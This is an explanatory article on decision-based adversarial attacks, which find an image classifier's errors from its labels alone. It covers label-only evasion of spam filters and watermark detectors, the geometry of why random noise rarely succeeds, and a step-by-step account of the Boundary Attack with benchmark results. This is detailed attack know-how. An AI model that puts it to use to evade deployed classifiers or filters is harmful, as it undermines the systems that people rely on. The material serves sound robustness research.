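# Decision-based adversarial attacks: finding a classifier's errors from accept-or-reject answers alone

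## What the attacker sees and what counts as success

A decision-based adversarial attack is a way of finding a classifier's mistakes by submitting inputs and seeing only the labels it returns. The attacker, who may well be a researcher testing a model, takes an input that the classifier gets right and looks for a nearly identical one that it gets wrong. These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them, and most experiments on them use image classifiers. Many of the attacks make random changes and keep the ones that pass a test, so the number of attempts they need also measures how well this general kind of search works when a single random guess almost never succeeds.

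*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, reproduces the best-known example of such a mistake. An image network called GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda. When a faint pattern of noise is added to the photograph, the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. The added pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to change the classifier's decision.

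### The classifier and its boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. This count is the input's dimension, d. We can treat the image as a point in a space with d axes, so that editing the image moves the point.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) give a compact version of the usual model in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. An input has d values, each between 0 and 1. A function F maps the input to one score per label, with the scores adding up to 1, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. This rule divides the input space into regions, one or more for each label. The top two scores tie on the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, so even a tiny step from there in the right direction is enough to change the label.

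How small a perturbation is depends on how one measures it. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. If an attacker moves every value in the 224 by 224 picture by 1/255 of the full range, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file, hardly anyone would notice. The L-infinity distance is about 0.004, but the L2 distance is about 1.5, because 150,528 tiny squares add up. If the attacker instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, the L2 distance falls to 1 and the L-infinity distance rises to 1, the largest it can be. Both measures only approximate what a person would see, and a result under one does not translate directly to the other.

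### Success as a yes-or-no test

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the nearest targeted success is at least as far from the original input as the nearest untargeted success, and often much farther.

For either goal, the adversarial criterion is a function φ(x) that returns +1 if the input x counts as a success and −1 if it does not. Chen and colleagues define φ as the sign of a margin, S. In the untargeted case, S is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original label. If a photograph of a tiger cat gets 0.80 for "tiger cat" and 0.13 for "lynx", the highest-scoring wrong label, then S is −0.67 and φ is −1. An attacker who sees only decisions can find φ by submitting the input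 to the classifier once, which counts as one query, but never learns S.

With x₀ for the source input (the original, correctly classified one), the attacker's problem is:

minimise distance(x, x₀) over all inputs x, subject to φ(x) = +1.

The minimum distance, r*, is the distance from the source input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and no attack can achieve a smaller one. An attack cannot measure r* directly. It can only find successful inputs at smaller and smaller distances, each of which is an upper bound on r*.

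The test φ can be almost anything. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) lists several versions besides the plain wrong label: the original label might have to drop out of the classifier's top k guesses, a confidence score might have to cross a threshold, or a speech recogniser's rate of wrongly transcribed words might have to exceed some level. The paper also points out that φ = +1 need not mean the classifier has erred. If the original label is "tiger cat", random static passes the test when the classifier gives it any other label, even though the classifier is right not to call it a tiger cat.

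So passing the test is easy, and an attack can begin from an input that already passes. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel at random and discard any image that the classifier gives the original label. For a targeted attack, they start from any picture that already gets the wanted label, such as a photograph of a dalmatian when the aim is to have a tiger cat labelled "dalmatian". These starting points differ too much from the source input to be useful, and the difficulty is in reducing that difference while still passing the test. Most earlier attacks instead started at the source input and moved away from it until the label changed.

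Starting from a success lets the attacker find a point on the boundary quickly. φ is +1 at the starting point and −1 at the source input, so the straight line between them must cross the boundary. The attacker can find a crossing by repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different values of φ. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. But a crossing on an arbitrary line is usually much farther from the source input than the closest point of the boundary is, so the attacker uses the remaining queries to find a closer one.

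### Four kinds of access

Attackers differ mainly in what the classifier returns to them. For example, suppose an attacker submits the tiger cat photograph with a little noise added, and the classifier computes the invented scores above.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker has to work with |
|---|---|
| White-box | The scores, the model's internals and the gradient: 150,528 numbers, one per value in the picture, giving how fast the margin S would change if that value rose |
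| Score-based | "Tiger cat" 0.80, "lynx" 0.13, and the remaining scores |
| Surrogate-based (transfer) | Scores and a gradient from the attacker's own model, perhaps "tiger cat" 0.74, which may or may not resemble the target's |
| Decision-based | "Tiger cat" |

A white-box attacker can get the best local direction from the gradient. A score-based attacker can estimate it by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. An attacker can also run a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope the result also fools the target. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations built on several surrogates succeeded up to 100% of the time in certain scenarios. The attacker needs a reasonable surrogate, though, and building one usually requires something like the target's training data.

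The decision-based attacker learns much less from each query. Suppose a second query, with a different pattern of noise, raises "lynx" from 0.13 to 0.25. A score-based attacker knows that the change helped. The decision-based attacker reads "tiger cat" both times and cannot tell which query was better. Each query settles at most one yes-or-no question, and away from the boundary small changes all get the same answer, so queries there reveal little. Close to the boundary the answers start to differ, which is why decision-based methods spend most of their queries there.

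Brendel and colleagues give two reasons to study such a restricted attacker. They argue that deployed systems rarely give out confidence scores, but a system that acts on its decisions can hardly hide them. They add that some defences only make the gradient useless, without changing the label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls both score-based and decision-based attacks "black-box", meaning that the attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond its replies. It describes the number of queries as the primary challenge for both.

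These categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Chen and colleagues count surrogate-based attacks as decision-based because the target only has to supply labels, whereas Brendel and colleagues keep them separate because they need extra data. Other attackers fall in between, seeing only the scores of the top few labels. Suya (2023), in *SoK*, built the strongest attack to date for this case and found that it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. Since an attacker can always ignore the extra information, this result reflects how much work has gone into each kind of attack. A published attack's performance may therefore fall short of what its information allows.

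### Label-only attacks before 2017

The problem of evading a classifier at minimum cost was first studied in spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game and computed the minimum-cost set of edits that would get a message past a naive Bayes filter, a simple model that adds up evidence from individual words. The adversary in this game knows the filter completely, so this is not really a decision-based attack, although later papers, including that of Brendel and colleagues, list it as one.

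A year later, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge as unrealistic and let the attacker see only labels. The spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and a test account for trying others. The filter is linear, so it gives each word a weight and blocks a message when the weights add up to more than a threshold. One of the paper's algorithms starts from the legitimate message and lists every word in which it differs from the spam the attacker wants to send. It then tries removing one difference, or replacing two with one, and keeps the edit if the filter still lets the message through. It stops when no such edit gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that this method uses at most twice as many word changes as the minimum needed to get the spam past the filter.

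They tried an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half the time it came within 17% of the minimum cost, and it was never more than 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 with a list of 1,000 random words against the easier filter to 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary against the harder one. These figures exclude runs that failed at the start because the permitted word changes could not isolate a single word that affected the verdict (16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other).

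This search isn't random, but it does start from a success, make small changes and keep those that preserve the success. Lowd and Meek also describe a case where this approach cannot work. The classifier accepts exactly two inputs, and the attacker starts with the one that is less desirable to the attacker. The better one can be found only by a lucky guess or a brute-force search whose length grows exponentially with the number of features, because there are no intermediate successes to keep. Linear filters are easier to attack because a chain of accepted messages leads from the bad solution to a good one.

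Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers that split the space into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They showed that an attacker can find a small change that evades the classifier without mapping the boundary. Suppose the region of blocked inputs is convex and the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to each value (the L1 distance). All inputs within a given distance of the source input form a diamond-like shape with 2d corners, where d is the number of values in an input. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything inside, so no evasion exists within that distance. If one corner gets through, the attacker has an evasion at that distance. Repeating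 the test at different distances closes in on the minimum, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with d.

They also show that when the blocked region is convex, any method that guarantees a near-optimal answer needs at least d queries in the worst case, which is more than 150,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image. If the attacker measures the size of the change by L2 distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with d. A method that uses fewer queries has to give up the worst-case guarantee and rely on the boundaries of real classifiers being easier to search than the worst case.

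Researchers studied a similar problem with digital watermarks, the faint patterns that publishers hide in images or music to identify copies. An attacker with a detector that reports only whether the watermark is present tries to remove it while changing the picture as little as possible. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that this is the same optimisation problem as evading a classifier, and that the two communities had been solving it separately. Watermarking researchers had already developed several attacks that used only yes-or-no answers. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack finds a point on the detector's boundary and descends from there towards a smaller change. It is guaranteed to find an optimal solution only if the boundary is convex, though it also gave usable results on some other boundaries. Other attacks took random walks along the edge of the detection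 region, which led defenders to cut small indents into that edge as traps.

So by 2017 neither the label-only setting nor the idea of walking along a boundary was new. But Brendel and colleagues wrote that no effective decision-based attack yet applied to deep neural networks and also scaled to natural image collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The nearest candidate used the target's labels to train a surrogate on synthetic inputs, and it worked on handwritten digits, where examples of the same class look much alike. Brendel and colleagues proposed the Boundary Attack, a random walk that keeps only the steps that stay adversarial. A simpler method is to pick one random direction from the source input and follow it until the label changes. This reaches the boundary, but they describe the resulting perturbations as plainly visible and orders of magnitude larger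 than those of the other kinds of attack.

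## Why one random change almost never works

A random direction meets the boundary far from the source input for a geometric reason, which a flat boundary is enough to show.

### How much of a random step points at the boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near a source input is a flat surface at the minimum distance, r*. The shortest path to it is along the perpendicular. A step in any other direction gets closer only by its component along that perpendicular, because the rest of the step runs parallel to the boundary.

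A direction in d dimensions is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. If the attacker draws it at random, no axis is favoured, so each square averages 1/d and the component along any one axis is typically about 1/√d. The same is true of the component perpendicular to the boundary. A random step of length L therefore moves only about L/√d towards the boundary, and it has to be about √d × r* long to get there. In three dimensions √d is only 1.7, but for a 224 by 224 colour image it is 388. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never meet it. Even if the attacker tries both ways along each line, half of the lines need a step longer than about 1.5 × √d × r*.

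*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved the √d result for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries and to a case between a random direction and the best one. In that case, the attacker picks m random directions, which span a random m-dimensional subspace, and finds the smallest perturbation in that subspace that changes the label. On average, the subspace captures a share m/d of the perpendicular's squared length. The best direction in it therefore has a component of √(m/d) along the perpendicular, and the perturbation has to be about √(d/m) × r* long. Setting m = d gives r* again, and m = 1 gives √d × r*.

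Because of the square root, even a small subspace can be useful. With m at 1% of d, or about 1,500 directions for the 224 by 224 image, the smallest successful perturbation in it is only about 10 r*, which may still be too faint to see. But the attacker has to search the subspace to get this gain, because a single random draw from a random subspace does no better than any other random direction.

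### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and a random direction has to travel so far that even a slight bend could matter. To measure the bend, Fawzi and colleagues take each point of the boundary between two labels and fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball. Their result holds with high probability if, for every wrong label whose boundary is close enough to matter,

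κ × (distance to that label's boundary) ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is a constant close to 1 when m is large. The smallest successful perturbation in the subspace is then between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(d/m) × r*. For small m the range is wider, because a few random directions can happen to point unusually well or badly.

For the nearest boundary, with ζ set to 1, the condition requires a ball with a radius of at least 5(d/m) × r*. A boundary with that radius of curvature bends by about a tenth of r* over a path of length √(d/m) × r*, so in effect, the bend must be small compared with the gap the attacker has to cross. If m is 1% of d, the radius must be at least 500 r*. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, the minimum rises to about 750,000 r*.

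They tested the prediction on four image networks. Two were small, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on tiny photographs, and two were larger and trained on ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 samples, drew a new random subspace for each sample, and used an optimisation method to estimate both r* and the smallest successful perturbation in the subspace. The average ratio of measured to predicted size was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and every m. Individual samples varied more, especially on the digits, where the standard deviation of the ratio reached 0.34 at the smallest m.

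The smallest m in these measurements was d/100. For a single random direction, the paper gives only an illustration, in which a network classifies a cauliflower as an artichoke once the noise is plainly visible. In plots of two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several labels meet, but the curvature in a slice is only a rough proxy for the κ in the theorem. The measurements are therefore good evidence for the √(d/m) rule but weaker evidence for its extreme case, m = 1.

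### What errors in noise reveal about nearby errors

Better evidence on single random draws comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They add Gaussian noise to an image, which means adding an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each value. The whole perturbation then has a length of about σ√d, but the part of it along the perpendicular is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The noise crosses a flat boundary only when that one number exceeds r*. If a share μ of noisy copies get a wrong label, the boundary must therefore be at

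distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This is the half-space model, so named because the errors fill everything on the far side of a flat surface.

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, have 3,072 values, so this noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. Adding dimensions increases the length of noise needed to hit an error by chance, without changing the distance to the nearest one. In three dimensions, the same noise would be about 0.17 long, which is shorter than that distance.

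Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, then used a white-box attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance the attack found was close to the flat-boundary prediction, though it is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

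One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. With noise of typical length 31.4, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The half-space model predicts a miniature poodle at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189, about 166 times closer than the noise. This was not even the nearest error. An untargeted attack found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. In a similar CIFAR-10 example the attack found an error at 0.159, farther away than the model predicts. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, although its stated error rate of 0.21% gives 0.115.)

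The flat-boundary model doesn't fit one handwritten-digit network that was trained on adversarial examples. The network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. Its boundary isn't close to flat, so its error rate in noise doesn't reliably predict how far away its nearest errors are.

A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, 99 draws in 100 fail, but at least half of all draws land within 0.23 of an error after moving a distance of 5.54. The attacker has no way of knowing which direction leads from a failed draw to a nearby error.

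### The odds for a small random step

An attacker who wants a small perturbation can't afford to travel √d × r*. Suppose the attacker allows twice the minimum, 2r*, and draws one random direction. The step crosses a flat boundary if at least half of its length lies along the perpendicular. In two dimensions this happens one time in three, and in three dimensions one time in four. In high dimensions the probability is approximately

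(3/4)^((d−1)/2) × 2/√(2πd).

The first factor comes from the shape of a sphere. The qualifying directions form a cap whose edge is a circle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) with a radius √(3/4), or about 0.87, times the sphere's radius. Each extra dimension multiplies the cap's share of the surface by roughly 0.87.

The table gives the results for three common image sizes, calculated for an idealised flat boundary rather than measured on a network.

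| Image | d | Chance that one random step of length 2r* crosses | Typical distance in one random direction | Best of a million random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | about 10^−50 | 28 r* | 6 r* |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | about 10^−194 | 55 r* | 11 r* |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | about 10^−9406 | 388 r* | 80 r* |

A real classifier has more than one wrong label, but this hardly helps the attacker. ImageNet networks usually choose among 1,000 labels. If all 999 wrong ones had flat boundaries at least r* away, the chance of success would rise by a factor of at most 999, from about 10^−9406 to about 10^−9403. The boundary's shape matters much more. If the boundary surrounded the source input like a shell at distance r*, every step of length 2r* would cross it. The measurements above suggest that real boundaries are much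 closer to flat.

### Drawing many directions and keeping the best

An attacker can try more directions with best-of-N sampling, which draws N independent directions and keeps the one with the shortest distance to the boundary. This can need little more than one query per direction, because the attacker can test each new direction at the best distance so far and look for the exact crossing only if that test succeeds. Over a million draws, it would succeed about 14 times.

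The part of each direction along the perpendicular behaves almost exactly like a Gaussian number with standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of N such numbers is about √(2 ln N)/√d, so the best direction meets the boundary at about

√d / √(2 ln N) × r*.

For a million directions, the approximation √(2 ln N) gives 5.3, slightly above the exact expected maximum of a million standard normal numbers, which is about 4.9. Dividing 388 by 4.9 gives about 80, so after a million random directions on a 224 by 224 image, the attacker's perturbation is still about 80 times larger than necessary.

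Because of the logarithm, further improvement takes vastly more directions. Trying a thousand gets the attacker to about 120 r*, a million to about 80 r* and a billion to about 64 r*. Reaching 40 r* would take more than 10^21. Earlier draws don't help aim later ones, whereas a search that builds on its successes can start each attempt from the best point so far.

### Do newer networks behave the same way?

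Both sets of experiments used networks from before 2020. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often random noise changes a network's decision and how often a deliberate attack does. Its CIFAR-10 networks include ResNet-18, an older design, and five vision transformers, a type that neither earlier study tested. With ordinary training, a strong set of attacks called AutoAttack left none of the networks' decisions correct, while random noise of up to about 0.03 per value left between 97.6% and 99.3% of the correct decisions unchanged, averaged over 100 draws per image.

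Noise of 0.03 per value is large compared with r*. On a 32 by 32 colour image, its L2 length is about 1.0. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distances to the boundary for another CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-50. When they moved each image by 0.25 in the closest adversarial direction they could find, the network labelled only about 2% of the images correctly. If ResNet-18 has its boundary at similar distances, the noise was more than four times r* for nearly every image and still failed almost 98% of the time.

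Random noise does work on some images, though. On ResNet-18, about 90% of the images kept their label in at least 99% of draws. The other 10% must then account for most of the changes, with an average success rate of at least one draw in seven. These images presumably lie very close to the boundary. A few random draws are enough to find an error for them within the usual limit on perturbation size, although a deliberate search could probably find one with a much smaller perturbation.

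Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curves less in random subspaces than in subspaces made up of adversarial directions, which supports treating the boundary as flat when the direction is random. They found that the boundary stays close to the image across a large subspace, with up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a small perturbation changes the label. A random perturbation can still easily miss these directions, because only about 13% of its length lies inside any given 50-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional image space.

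### Why the nearest error is so close

The √d rule compares a random direction with the best one, but it doesn't explain why r* is so small. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that networks assign each label to far too many inputs. They found that the inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a particular label vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one kind of object vary along only about 20. They argue that a region spread over so many dimensions passes close to almost any image. Random draws can still fail, because a region can extend in nearly every dimension and fill only a minute fraction of the space immediately around a given image.

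Other researchers have tried to derive the closeness from high-dimensional geometry alone. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by scaling the same images to different resolutions. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose. But the usual proofs assume that each class of images is spread smoothly over the input space, and these images were concentrated in small regions. The paper leaves open whether the effect comes from the geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

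For the theoretical case of convolutional networks with random weights, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that adversarial examples exist at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input. They also showed that this is essentially the closest possible, and that a single step along the gradient can find such an example. If the boundary is flat enough for the √d rule to apply, a change in a random direction must be √d times larger, which makes it about as large as the image itself.

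### Large random changes often do work

Random noise often changes a label when the noise is large enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried noise of up to 0.12 per value, four times the earlier limit. ResNet-18 then kept only 47% of its correct decisions, and the five transformers kept between 73% and 88%. Random draws rarely find small perturbations that change the label. An attacker who accepts a heavily distorted image can often get a wrong label within a few queries, and the Boundary Attack starts from such an image.

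## The Boundary Attack, step by step

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues moves its starting image towards the source input in many small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the attack still succeeds. The group's published code shortens the untargeted search a little by not starting from pure static. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, a documentation page for the group's collection of attack programs, the code starts from a mixture, made by blending the source input with static until the classifier mislabels it.

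### How the attacker makes a proposal

Let x be the current image and D its L2 distance from the source input, x₀. Two small numbers set the step sizes: δ for the random part of the step and ε for the part that leads towards the source. For each proposal, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw one random number from a standard normal distribution for each of the d values in the image.
2. Rescale the whole list of numbers to length δ × D. Call the result η and add it to x.
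3. Slide the new point along its line to x₀ until it is again exactly D away from x₀. The point is now on a sphere around the source input, and the net effect so far is a sideways move.
4. Move the point a fraction ε of the way towards x₀.
5. Query the classifier. If the image still meets the adversarial criterion, it replaces x. Otherwise x stays as it was, and the attacker draws again.

In symbols, the sideways point s and the proposal x′ are

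s = x₀ + D × (x + η − x₀) / ‖x + η − x₀‖

x′ = x₀ + (1 − ε) × (s − x₀),

where ‖·‖ is the L2 length. The distance from x′ to x₀ is (1 − ε) × D, whatever random numbers came up. So the attacker never spends a query on finding out whether a proposal is closer to the source input, because every proposal is. The query tests only whether the closer image still fools the classifier.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 255, so the program changes any value outside that range to the nearest limit. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the source input is within the range and the change can only bring a value closer to the corresponding value in the source.

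Step 3 matters because a random step in 150,528 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line back to the source, and a perpendicular step increases the distance to the source, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than its other sides. Without the correction, a random step of 1% of D would leave the new image farther from the source about 97% of the time.

Ideally, Brendel and colleagues would have drawn each step from the most spread-out distribution that satisfies three constraints: the values stay in range, the whole step has length δ × D, and the distance falls by ε × D. Sampling from that distribution is difficult, so they used the steps above as a shortcut, which approximately meets the length constraint when d is large and the steps are small. They expected the best proposal distribution to depend on the subject matter and the model, and were surprised by how well plain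 Gaussian noise worked on images. The loop of changing, testing and keeping resembles evolution strategies, an older family of random search methods.

### How the attacker sets the step sizes

The attacker wastes queries on tiny gains if the steps are too small, and nearly every proposal fails if they are too large. The best sizes change as the image approaches the source, so the attack adjusts δ and ε using separate success rates for the two parts of the step. Measuring both rates takes an extra query, because the attacker tests the sideways point first and, only if that succeeds, moves inwards and tests again.

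The rule for δ relies on the boundary being nearly flat over short distances. When the current image is on a flat boundary, about half of all small sideways steps land on the side where the label is wrong. If the success rate is well below half, the steps are probably long enough for curvature to matter, and the attacker reduces δ. If the rate is close to half or higher, the attacker can increase δ. Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, which optimise using a simple local approximation only as far as it has proved accurate.

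The attack adjusts the size of the inward step, ε, according to how often that step succeeds. The paper gives 25% as an example of the success rate below which ε should shrink, while the version that Wiyatno and colleagues describe aims for about 50%. The method does not depend on the exact figure. In the current version of Foolbox, both step sizes start at 0.01, and each adjustment multiplies or divides them by 1.5. Six increases in a row take a step from 1% of the distance to about 11%, so the attack can speed up quickly while the image is still deep inside the region of wrong labels, where almost every step succeeds.

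Implementations also differ in how many random directions they try at a time. The pseudo-code in Wiyatno and colleagues draws a batch of proposals from the same starting image and keeps the closest one that succeeds. The older Foolbox code allows up to 25 directions per iteration and 5,000 iterations by default, or 125,000 in all.

### A worked example with two values

Suppose an "image" has only two values and the source input is (0, 0). The classifier gives a wrong label whenever the second value is at least 3, so the boundary is a straight line. The nearest point on it is (0, 3), so the minimum distance r* is 3. The attacker starts at (4, 3), which is on the boundary at distance 5 from the source, and keeps δ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1.

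The first draw is (−0.5, 1.2). The attacker rescales it to length 1, which is 0.2 × 5, and adds it to the current point to get (3.62, 3.92), at distance 5.33. Sliding the point back to distance 5 gives (3.39, 3.68). The second value is still above 3, so the sideways step succeeds. The inward step multiplies both values by 0.9 and gives (3.05, 3.31), at distance 4.5. The label is still wrong, so the attacker keeps this point. The table continues from there.

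| Proposal | Draw | Sideways point | After the inward step | Result | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 1.2) | (3.39, 3.68) | (3.05, 3.31) | Kept | 4.50 |
| 2 | (1.2, −0.5) | (3.58, 2.73) | Not tried | Sideways step failed | 4.50 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (2.33, 3.85) | (2.10, 3.46) | Kept | 4.05 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.31, 3.33) | (2.08, 2.99) | Inward step failed | 4.05 |
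| 5 | (−1.0, 0.0) | (1.41, 3.80) | (1.27, 3.42) | Kept | 3.65 |

These five proposals used nine queries and reduced the distance from 5 to 3.65. The attacker never learned where the nearest point was. Only the proposals that happened to move towards it left room for an inward step, so the attacker's point drifted in that direction.

One more success would bring the distance to 3.28. After that, a 10% step would end at 2.95, which is less than r*, so it would fail in every direction. The attacker would have to reduce ε to get any closer. In general, ε can't exceed 1 − r*/D, and this limit falls to zero as D approaches r*. That is why Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as converged when ε shrinks to zero.

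With real images, ε has to be far smaller than this limit long before the attack ends. In two dimensions, one of the two sideways directions leads straight towards the nearest point, but in 150,528 dimensions a random sideways step has almost no component in that direction. If the boundary is again flat and the current image lies on it at twice the minimum distance, the limit 1 − r*/D would allow a step of 50%. But a calculation like the one for single random steps shows that, even with a well-chosen δ of about 0.4%, only one draw in six leaves room for an inward step of 0.001% or more. The attack can still make steady progress with steps this small, but it needs a great many of them.

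The current version of Foolbox stops when ε falls below 10^−7. On the flat-boundary model, an attack on an image of this size would be within a few per cent of r* at that point. With the default limit of 25,000 steps, the attack may end before ε gets that small. A very small ε shows only that small random steps are unlikely to find a closer success, and the boundary might still be closer to the source input somewhere else.

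### How small the perturbations were

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on five undefended networks: one for the handwritten digits of MNIST, one for CIFAR-10, and three for ImageNet (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3). They drew 1,000 validation images at random for each of the two smaller datasets and used 250 images for ImageNet. For each image, they divided the squared L2 length of the perturbation by the number of values in the image. An attack's score on a network was the median of these figures, with lower scores being better. Separate tests covered a defence called defensive distillation and two commercial models from Clarifai.

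The scores are easier to read if every value is divided by the size of the allowed range, the convention that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) describe for their software in *Foolbox*. The square root of a score is then a typical change per value, as a share of full brightness. A score of 1.0 × 10^−7 means a typical change of about 0.0003, or a twelfth of one brightness step.

The researchers compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and looks for the smallest step in that direction that changes the label. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. The attack of Carlini and Wagner is a more elaborate gradient search that takes thousands of steps.

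| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10^−2 | 2.5 × 10^−5 | 1.0 × 10^−6 | 1.0 × 10^−6 | 9.7 × 10^−7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10^−3 | 5.8 × 10^−6 | 1.9 × 10^−7 | 7.5 × 10^−8 | 5.2 × 10^−8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10^−3 | 7.5 × 10^−6 | 5.7 × 10^−7 | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 7.6 × 10^−8 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10^−3 | 5.6 × 10^−6 | 2.9 × 10^−7 | 1.0 × 10^−7 | 6.5 × 10^−8 |

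The Boundary Attack found the smallest perturbations on CIFAR-10, by a small margin, and the second smallest on the other four networks. Because the scores are squared distances, the attacks differ less in distance than in score. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's, a third shorter than Carlini and Wagner's, and less than a third as long as FGSM's. It achieved this using only the classifier's labels, and best-of-N sampling would fall far short of these results.

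The comparison shows that the Boundary Attack kept up with the gradient attacks of 2017, but it doesn't show how close the attack came to the true minimum. An attack that always found r* would have the lowest score in every column, and none of the four does, so all four may have been some way off. The comparison also puts two of the rivals at a slight disadvantage. FGSM usually moves every value by the same amount, which suits the L-infinity distance better than L2, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with its default settings. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), from the same group, turns the idea into a white-box attack. The new attack also starts from an adversarial input far from the original and follows the boundary inwards, but it uses gradients to find out which way the boundary runs.

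The smallest perturbations would mostly disappear if the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary image file, because these files store brightness in whole steps and a typical change is a twelfth of a step. The ImageNet scores therefore apply to an attacker who can send unrounded numbers to the network.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks were harder, and the Boundary Attack did worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack in every case. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target was the next label in the list, with the last label wrapping round to the first. On ImageNet, the target was a random label, the same for both attacks.

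| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.8 × 10^−3 | 3.0 × 10^−5 | 5.7 × 10^−6 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 × 10^−3 | 3.3 × 10^−5 | 9.9 × 10^−6 |

In terms of distance, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 5% longer on CIFAR-10, 16% longer on MNIST and 32% longer on VGG-19. Whether the attack was targeted made a bigger difference than which attack was used. On VGG-19, the typical targeted perturbation was almost six times as long as the untargeted one. ImageNet has many labels that resemble each other, so an untargeted attack often has a wrong label close by, while a random target may be nothing like the picture.

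### Where a run ends

An attack that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local minimum, a point from which every small step either fails or leads away from the source input. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image to see how much the outcome depended on chance. Five runs ended with scores between 4.4 × 10^−8 and 4.8 × 10^−8, and the other five between 9.8 × 10^−8 and 1.0 × 10^−7. The perturbations within each group looked alike, so the runs apparently found two separate minima.

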